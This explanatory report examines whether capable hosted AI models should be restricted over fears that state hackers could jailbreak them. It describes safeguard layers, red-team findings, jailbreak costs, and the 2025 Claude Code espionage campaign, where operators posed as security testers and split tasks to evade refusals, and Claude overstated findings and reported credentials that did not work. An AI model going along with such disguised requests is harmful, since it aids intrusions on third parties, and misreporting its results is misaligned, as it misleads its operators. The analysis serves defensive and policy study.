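# Restricting AI Models Because State-Linked Hackers Could Jailbreak Them

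## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers of large AI models train them to refuse requests that would help someone break into a computer system, and add further checks in case the training fails. None of these protections is perfect. Some governments and companies have concluded that only approved users should have access to the most capable models, because hackers working for a hostile state could get past the protections, for example by talking a model out of its refusals, and then use it.

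According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy them. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

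Spelled out, the argument for restriction has five steps:

1. The model can do, or plan, work that matters in an intrusion, meaning an unauthorised entry into a computer system.
2. People can bypass the model's safeguards.
3. State-linked groups will try to bypass them, and can succeed.
4. The bypassed model gives those groups uplift: they can do things with it that they could not do with the other tools available to them.
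5. Restricting access denies the model to them at an acceptable cost.

The argument has five steps and fails if any one of them is false. For example, a model needs no restriction if it is useless to hackers, even if its safeguards are weak, or if it is very useful to them but they already have a free model that is just as good. A reader can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion, because if each step has an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, all five together have about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power).

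Each step can be tested. Developers and government institutes can measure how well a model hacks, and they can pay people to attack its safeguards. Threat reports record what state-linked groups have done with AI. Testers can measure uplift by giving the same task to other tools and comparing the results. The effect of a restriction is probably the hardest to test, because a group that has found a way around it has good reason to keep that secret.

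CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that US officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. This inference from step 2 to step 3 needs some support. A researcher can stop after writing up a bypass, but a hacking team has to keep it working through a whole operation while the developer watches for misuse and closes accounts. However, a state can pay skilled people to search for months, and they will not tell the developer what they find.

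### The stages of an intrusion

The stages of an attack are usually described in the terms of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Its "tactics" are an attacker's goals at a given moment, and they correspond closely to the phases of an attack, as IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* explains. The attacker first gathers information for planning, which is called reconnaissance, and sets up the servers, accounts and tools that the operation will need. The attacker then gets into the network and runs malicious code there. Next, according to a plain-language list from the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attacker tries to keep a foothold, gain higher-level permissions and avoid detection. In espionage, the last stages are moving through the network, collecting data and taking it out. The catalogue now also covers attackers' use of AI. For the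 October 2026 edition, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

"Planning" covers the work before a break-in: choosing a target, finding out what systems it runs and who works there, looking for a weak point, and preparing the tools. Much of this looks like ordinary research or the daily work of network defenders, and security specialists call it dual use. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 by how much answering them would help attackers compared with defenders, and it puts planning and break-ins in different categories.

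| Work | Anthropic's category | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people and networks; scanning publicly accessible systems | Low-risk dual use | Many requests allowed, a large fraction blocked as a precaution |
| Finding software flaws that other models or tools can already find | Low-risk dual use | The same |
| Finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
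| Writing exploits, breaking in, raising permissions, moving through a network | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
| Writing malware, hiding from detection, taking stolen data out | Prohibited | Blocked |

A team that wants help only with scouting may therefore need no bypass, so restricting a model because someone found one would be an odd response to that use. The argument is stronger for the lower rows, especially finding unknown flaws and writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. The worst case is a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it or has fixed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that there is usually no defence against such an attack until someone notices it.

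### Hosted models, open-weight models and jailbreaks

A developer's options for dealing with misuse depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company. Users send it text and get text back, but never hold a copy of the model. The developer can check what goes in and what comes out, keep records and close accounts. To use Fable 5, for example, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get past the safeguards (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

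An open-weight model has files that anyone can download and run. Once someone has a copy on their own machine, the developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) covers the difference in risk. The five-step argument is about hosted models, because those are the only ones developers can still restrict access to. Open-weight models are relevant mainly as some of the tools hackers already have.

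"Safeguards" are everything a developer adds to stop misuse, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring past use, banning accounts and running safety classifiers. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the common form, in which the user wraps a forbidden request in additional text that tricks the system into answering.

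Jailbreaks differ greatly in scope. A universal jailbreak is one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. The best-known early example, "Do Anything Now", dates from the first months of ChatGPT and worked on almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one task or a few. CNAS uses "universal" for a method that may carry over into unrelated subjects, while Anthropic, writing about Fable 5, uses it for any method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, even if it unlocks nothing else. A technique that works only for hacking could therefore be universal by Anthropic's definition but fall short of the top of CNAS's scale.

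A jailbreak's scope matters because an intrusion has many stages. If a jailbreak only gets a model to write one kind of exploit, the attacker has to do the rest by other means, whereas a universal jailbreak might help at every stage, from the break-in to the theft of data.

Few people dispute step 2 if it means only that some jailbreak exists. A model learns from examples which requests are allowed and which are forbidden, and CNAS argues that because no model generalises perfectly from its examples, there is always some gap to exploit. Anthropic also suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. People still disagree about how broad the available jailbreaks are and how much time and skill it takes to find one.

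### State-linked groups and attribution

A state-linked group is a hacking team that works for a government, is paid by one, or is tolerated by one. In a study of the hackers who support Russia's war on Ukraine, the London think tank Chatham House (2026) included units that intelligence services formally task, criminal gangs that the state tolerates, and companies that sell hosting or custom tools. Sandworm is at the official end of this range: in a 2020 indictment, US prosecutors treated it as part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Conti, a gang that locked up victims' data and demanded payment, was somewhere in the middle.

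Where a group stands on this range affects the argument. A GRU unit has trained staff and its own tools, so it is well placed to find a jailbreak and may have less to gain from one. A tolerated criminal gang may be in the opposite position, since criminals have fewer resources than states and are less likely to use novel techniques, according to the Congressional Research Service. Evidence that the strongest groups can jailbreak a model is thus not yet evidence that the model gives them much. (The two kinds of skill can come apart, though. Someone may be an expert at breaking into networks and a beginner at manipulating language models, and Anthropic scores the two separately in its draft scheme for grading jailbreaks.)

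Attribution means inferring who hackers work for, since they do not announce it. Investigators examine the attackers' methods and malicious software, trace the servers that controlled the software, consider who had a motive to attack the victim, and compare their findings with what other agencies and companies know. Attackers make this harder by erasing records, switching to new servers and disguising their activity as legitimate. Investigators therefore usually state how confident they are in their conclusion, using levels that the Congressional Research Service defines. High confidence means they consider the attribution beyond a reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, but other explanations are still possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to a particular actor but has significant gaps. Microsoft, which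 tracks hundreds of groups, gives a new one a temporary "Storm" number until it has high confidence about who is behind it.

The weight of the claim also depends on who makes it. The Congressional Research Service ranks court findings, indictments and official statements above research by private companies, which usually cannot see classified intelligence. An AI developer that reports a state-linked group among its users would rank with the private companies, although it can see what the group typed, which is evidence nobody else has.

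International law sets a stricter standard. The same Chatham House (2026) study distinguishes technical attribution, which is forensic work, from political attribution, in which one government publicly names another, and from legal attribution. A state is legally responsible if, for instance, the hackers are one of its organs or acted under its instructions, direction or control. Investigators can seldom prove this about a loosely tied group. A government that wants to keep a model from such groups does not need that proof, because it is acting on a risk rather than assigning blame for a past attack.

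### Uplift

Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow. Anthropic calls it "capability gain" and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the gain to an attacker would have been large. The same discovery today would give an attacker no gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

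Much of the dispute in June 2026 was over this step. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware. Dozens of security practitioners replied in an open letter, quoted by CyberScoop, that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Sacks was judging what the model can do once someone has bypassed its safeguards, while the practitioners were judging how much better it is than the next best model. Step 4 depends on that difference.

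Their measure has a weakness. If four hosted models are equally good at finding flaws, each developer can point to the other three and report no uplift, even though the four together have given attackers something new. That is a good reason not to single out one model, but it does not show that all four should stay on general sale. Comparing hosted models with open-weight ones avoids this problem, because no order can recall open-weight models. The gap between the leading closed models and open-weight ones has narrowed sharply. RUSI, a British defence think tank, judges in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that some open releases are closing in on the leading systems in tests of hacking skill, while closed models keep their advantage in the hardest exploitation work.

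Hackers who already have every skill an operation requires still get uplift from a model if it lets them work faster or attack more victims at once. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in 2025 to automate most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets.

### From an account ban to an export order

An access restriction is any rule on who may use a model, whether the developer or a government sets it. The mildest is a ban on one account. Developers also exclude whole countries. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic excludes China. Developers can also ask for proof of identity, or use vetted access, which means giving a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to approved organisations or verified people. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share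 one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and a small number of partners got Mythos 5 for defensive work.

Governments have stronger tools. The June 2026 order required a licence for any export of the two models and for their transfer to a foreign national inside the United States. US law calls such a transfer a deemed export and treats it as an export to that person's own country. Lawyers may dispute whether these rules cover hosted models, because a foreign user only sends requests to a remote server. Export control specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access.

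Step 5 asks whether a restriction would keep the model from the hackers, and how much harm it would do to other users. The hackers might still get access. In a joint advisory on the copying of American models, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe a grey market of proxies through which Chinese companies get round American developers' country blocks, and a spy agency could presumably buy from the same sellers. The restriction might also affect many other people. An order about foreigners shut out Americans as well because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. There may also be a less disruptive remedy. CNAS lists possible responses to a jailbreak, starting with a patch and moving through broader corrections to the safeguards to identity checks and the end of public access. If a patch would be enough, the harm to other users is hard to justify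 even where the restriction would work.

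## How well model safeguards hold against a skilled attacker

Anyone who wants to use a hosted model for an intrusion has to get past several safeguards, which act at different times. The earliest is the model's own tendency to refuse. During training, the developer gives the model many harmful requests and rewards refusals, which makes it likely, but not certain, to refuse similar requests later. The early jailbreaks worked by overcoming this tendency.

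Safety classifiers act while the model is answering. Fable 5 has two stages of them, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges, including some altered to resemble jailbreaks, and on attacks that its automated testing systems generated. It gave extra weight to long "agentic" tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, because it regards these as the route to widespread abuse.

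When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, the model underlying Fable 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials with its safeguards off, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of exploit writing, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so an attacker might get some work out of the stronger model before the switch.

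OpenAI has built similar layers around its GPT-5.6 models. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI reasons that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so it places barriers along the whole chain. One barrier is refusal training, and another pauses an answer midway while a separate system checks it.

Classifiers are separate from the model, so they keep running when a prompt overcomes the model's refusals. Anthropic made this point after a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the researcher's examples, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The security writer Schneier (2026) nevertheless concluded in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had bypassed the restriction within days. Much of this disagreement is about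 how much a prompt has to unlock to count as a jailbreak.

The last layer is a review after the fact, in which Anthropic searches stored traffic for patterns of misuse, some of which may be visible only across many conversations. It can then close accounts and retrain the classifiers on what it finds. Closing an account interrupts a group's work, even if the group can open another, and a group still searching for a jailbreak leaves a record of blocked requests. Most published tests leave this layer out, since invited testers presumably don't have to worry about losing their accounts.

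### Four classes of request and a safety margin

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Fable 5 blocks the first two, although security professionals do high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits, every day in authorised tests. Legitimate and criminal versions of this work differ in who does it and whether they have permission. Anthropic expects to keep blocking both versions until it can better limit such work to people it knows to be honest. The classifiers are not meant to block benign work, which includes secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

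Whether a request to find software flaws counts as high risk depends on what other models can find, so Anthropic can allow more of these requests as its competitors catch up. It had done so by September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, explains that anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source code.

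No classifier perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This band of requests is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and 100 of the 10,000 requests that arrive in a day are harmful.

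| Danger score (invented) | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 8,000 | 1 |
| 20–39 | 1,200 | 4 |
| 40–59 | 500 | 10 |
| 60–79 | 150 | 25 |
| 80–100 | 50 | 60 |

If the developer blocks every request that scores 60 or more, the classifier misses 15 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 200 of the 9,900 harmless ones (2%). At a threshold of 40, it misses 5 and wrongly blocks 700 (7%). At 20, it misses 1 and wrongly blocks 1,900 (19%). Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 blocks 50 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops, and lowering it from 40 to 20 blocks 300 more for each.

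A wide margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a jailbreak takes 30 points off the score of any request. A request for an exploit that would have scored 80 then scores 50, which gets it past a blocking threshold of 60 but not one of 40. The jailbreak still works on requests just above the lower threshold, but most of those are harmless. In June 2026 Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor in this way, including the Amazon researchers' finding that led to the export order. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests.

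Error rates per request can understate or overstate the risk, because an attacker can retry but may also need many successes in a row. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests at random, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). But if an operation takes 20 steps and a jailbreak gets each step through 90% of the time, the whole operation succeeds only about 12% of the time without retries (0.9^20). A jailbreak that reliably gets single answers may therefore work poorly for running an intrusion.

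### What red teams have found

Developers test safeguards by having people or programs attack them, which is called red-teaming. The best public result for the safeguards dates from January 2026. According to CNAS, testers made 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards over more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak, although they found narrower ones.

This success depended on the methods testers had at the time. In February the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, developed an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Anthropic researchers then ran it against the company's deployed classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers, depending on the model.

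OpenAI's models have done worse in AISI's tests. In April 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had chosen for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version held. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's system card, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks AISI reported and took measures against them.

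The evidence on Fable 5 is less clear because two statements seem to conflict. On 26 June, CNAS cited the system card as evidence that AISI had built a jailbreak within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak.

AISI's findings, which Anthropic reproduces in the card, are compatible with both. Within a few hours, AISI developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes carried the model through several steps of a malicious agentic task, but it did not reliably produce complete long tasks. CNAS left out this last qualification. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal only if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and one that cannot reliably finish long tasks falls short of that. "No universal jailbreak"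 is therefore true on Anthropic's definition, even though AISI partly succeeded. AISI was also still improving the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. It warned against comparing its times with those for other models, since it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

Anthropic's other testers had less success, in some cases under conditions that favoured the defence. In a public bug bounty, a contest that pays for successful attacks, participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, both for fairly simple tasks. But they were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They also could not automate their attacks heavily or go back a step after a block, limits that a real attacker would not accept.

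An automated attacker that Anthropic built could take up to 400 turns per task and go back. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, each with its ordinary safeguards. This is probably the clearest evidence that the new safeguards were a large improvement, since the attacker was the same each time. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic engaged, still got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox after spending five days adapting an earlier attack to the launch version of the safeguards. The company spent roughly five more days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking without finding a universal jailbreak.

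The September tests of Fable 5.1 gave similar results. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, but never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would make these jailbreaks nearly useless to an attacker, but it does not claim to have measured this.

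### What a universal jailbreak costs

The research organisation FAR.AI has tried to measure what it takes to find a jailbreak. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) tested 1,500 candidates, most of them built from publicly known techniques. Of these, 1,000 were combinations drawn at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The researchers tried the candidates on 72 harmful requests in each of five domains and called a candidate universal in a domain if it worked on at least 75% of that domain's requests.

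The cost estimate covers the random search. It assumes the attacker saves money by trying each candidate on 8 requests, testing it on about 100 only if it works on at least 4 of the 8, and stopping at the first one that proves reliable.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
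| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

(FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of only $24 for Grok's weakest domain. That appears to be a simple average, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, and it is lower because many of the jailbreaks resemble each other.)

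The entries of "over $14,200" are lower bounds, because no candidate worked in those cases. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind would work, so an attacker should expect to try more than 300 before one works. The bound applies only to that kind of candidate. Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, although they note these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. They also tested only chat, not agentic tasks, and assumed that the attacker already had their software.

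These limits probably explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol when AISI had found them in every round. AISI's specialists were developing new attacks and using them on versions that OpenAI had not yet finished fixing. The $14,200 is therefore a reasonable guide to what an attacker using known tricks would face, but a poor guide to what a team that can invent its own would face. Skill mattered even within FAR.AI's own test, where 385 of the 500 hand-picked candidates were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones.

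### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Even when a jailbreak succeeds, the model may answer less well because it has to work through a disguised request. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. If the loss were large, developers could worry less about the jailbreaks they fail to stop.

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and had the models answer multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could think at length. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost just 2%. The stronger models lose less partly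 because they are better at decoding disguised text.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to intrusions. The questions were harmless stand-ins for harmful ones, and none concerned hacking. Losses were greater on questions that took more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment with an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards lost 40% on average. An intrusion resembles the agentic task more than it does a biology quiz. However, AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve that model's scores on public tests of offensive hacking, according to Penligent. This evidence is more direct, and it suggests that a developer should not count on the performance loss from jailbreaking to protect anyone from a skilled attacker.

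### Why nobody expects perfect resistance

Training a classifier on more examples can narrow the gaps in what it has learned, but that does not help when honest and hostile users send the same words. A classifier can read the request and the conversation around it, but it cannot check whether a computer system's owner has agreed to an attack. Defensive work also overlaps with offensive work, since fixing a flaw means finding it first. As the blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-5.6*, "You either can write secure code, or you cannot." In the September tests, Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1, but Anthropic reviewed them and judged that all consisted of requests its policy permits. Anthropic could have blocked those requests only by also blocking ordinary programming and teaching.

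### What these costs mean to a state

A government could easily afford these sums. Even the 1,700 hours behind Anthropic's January result amount to about one person's working year, and a team of ten could do the same work in a little over a month. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but a state can keep a team working for much longer. It seems safest to assume that a well-staffed agency could find a narrow jailbreak of any hosted model and, with enough time, probably a broad one for most.

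Keeping a jailbreak working may be harder than finding one. If, to use invented numbers again, a team needs two weeks to find a jailbreak and the developer fixes it after one week of use, the team has the unlocked model only a third of the time. Each new search also exposes more of its accounts. How soon the developer notices depends largely on how the team uses the model. An agency that asks a few valuable questions may go unnoticed for months, while one that runs the model against hundreds of targets creates the kind of pattern monitoring is designed to catch. OpenAI's stated aim for GPT-5.6, quoted by thezvi, is "making malicious use at scale harder", which is a more modest goal than preventing it.

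A jailbreak kept secret would also be missing from the public record. In September Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Its example of one was a universal jailbreak that is easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak known to only one intelligence service would not fit that description, and Anthropic might have no evidence of it.

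A state can also attack a different model. A universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs about $200, according to FAR.AI, so an agency has little reason to spend months on the best-protected model unless it needs capabilities that easier targets lack.

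## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

In mid-September 2025, nine months before the export order, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. Claude Code is a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run computer code with little supervision. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. People cite this case more often than any other as proof that a state-linked group can get past a hosted model's safeguards. Most of what outsiders know about the operation comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November.

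Writers on AI and security have since treated the campaign as very important. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, calls it "a qualitative change", and *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) says it "settled a question that had been theoretical until then". The second claim is fair if the question is whether such a group would try to misuse a hosted model and could have some success. It is much less clear that Claude gave the group anything it could not have had otherwise.

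### What the hackers built

Before any break-in, people had to write a framework, a program that ran the operation and used Claude for individual tasks. The framework tracked the progress of each attack, assigned tasks to several copies of Claude, and used the results to choose the next task. Claude could act on other computers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a model to other software. Most of that software consisted of free tools that security testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers.

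Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. So the group had capable programmers before Claude helped with any intrusions.

Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators misrepresented the work as legitimate security testing and split it into small tasks that each looked harmless. If they were working from China, they also got past Anthropic's country ban, which covered Claude Code from the start, as Chow reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026).

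### Who did what

Anthropic divides the campaign into six stages.

| Stage | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Picked the organisations and started the framework | Very little |
| Scouting | Reviewed the results | Catalogued systems and possible weak points at several targets at once |
| Finding and testing flaws | Approved the move to a real break-in | Looked for flaws, wrote exploits and checked that they worked |
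| Moving through the network | Reviewed stolen credentials and authorised their use on sensitive systems | Collected credentials and tested which systems they opened |
| Collecting data | Approved what to take out | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |
| Documentation | Apparently passed access on to other teams | Kept written records throughout, so that work could resume after a break |

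In one break-in, Claude scanned the target and found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. It wrote an exploit and confirmed that the flaw was usable. After an operator read the findings and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit and started exploring the internal network. Anthropic estimates that Claude worked on this sequence for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. In a shorter post of the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

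Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. The estimate presumably leaves out building the framework, which came before the tactical work. It also doesn't measure how much of the skill Claude supplied. People who take six of an attack's 60 steps have done a tenth of the work, but those six may include choosing the target and deciding when to risk a break-in. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used the phrase "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which fits these details better than most of the headlines did.

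At the peak of the campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's shorter post originally said "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this the next day, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* still gives the wrong figure, "thousands of actions per second". Anthropic treats the true rate as proof that nobody was directing each step by hand. That seems right, since no one can type that quickly. However, an ordinary script can also send several requests a second, so the speed alone does not show how many of the decisions Claude made.

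### Errors and failed break-ins

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every claimed result, which offset some of the time they saved. Anthropic regards this as still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that Claude's unreliability may explain the low success rate. Some of the targets were probably also well defended. A handful of break-ins might still be a good result for a small amount of staff time, and nobody can judge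 that without knowing how often the same group succeeds by its usual methods.

Later accounts have tended to exaggerate the campaign. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the hackers breached at least 30 organisations, but that is the number they targeted. At a congressional hearing that December, Representative Seth Magaziner called it an AI-powered attack "against our country" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, had described the targets in his written testimony as foreign governments and global companies, some of which may be American. Anthropic has not named any of the victims.

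### How Anthropic noticed, and what it could stop

One of Anthropic's automated systems raised an alert, and human investigators took over. Graham testified that this happened within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. When Magaziner asked why it took so long, Graham answered that the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, divided the work into pieces that looked benign separately, and spread it over many accounts.

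The investigation took ten more days, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. If some accounts stayed active until the end, the group had access to Claude for up to three and a half weeks after its first confirmed attack.

Anthropic could see and stop the campaign only because it hosted the model. Graham called this visibility "an enormous strategic advantage" for the United States. But the warnings to victims may have mattered more than the account bans, because closing an account does not remove a back door that hackers have already left in a victim's network, and Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

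Anthropic also improved its cyber classifiers in response to the campaign, so the case is evidence about its 2025 safeguards, not those around Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports no malicious hacking with the company's Fable or Mythos models, although Fable 5 was on sale for only the last part of that period.

### What the attribution rests on

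Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security three grounds for linking the group to the Chinese Communist Party. Technical evidence came from the network the hackers used to disguise their traffic. Their targets matched those Chinese state hackers are known to pursue. They also kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and stopped for national holidays. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and the group's behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that the targets suited the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said that the operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and that he could not disclose all the evidence.

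The operators' working hours are the weakest evidence for the attribution to China. Several other countries share China's time zone, and anyone who wants to look Chinese can keep Chinese hours and holidays. The choice of targets is somewhat better evidence, but many governments would like to read the files of foreign ministries and technology companies. The attribution therefore rests mostly on the infrastructure evidence, which Anthropic has not published. Anthropic could see the accounts and what the operators typed, so it may well be correct, but readers have to take its "high confidence" largely on trust.

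Later documents add little. The MITRE ATT&CK entry for the campaign attributes it to a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. The entry draws on Anthropic's own account, so it does not independently confirm that account. In September 2026 Anthropic referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", but this may only be looser phrasing, as the company did not withdraw its earlier judgement.

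Some observers found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group has access to private models and would expect a company like Anthropic to catch it. She concluded that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. This is hard to reconcile with their efforts to hide. Graham offers a simpler explanation, that they probably chose Claude because it was good at writing code and carrying out long tasks. A group might reasonably risk losing some accounts to use a better tool.

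### What outside researchers objected to

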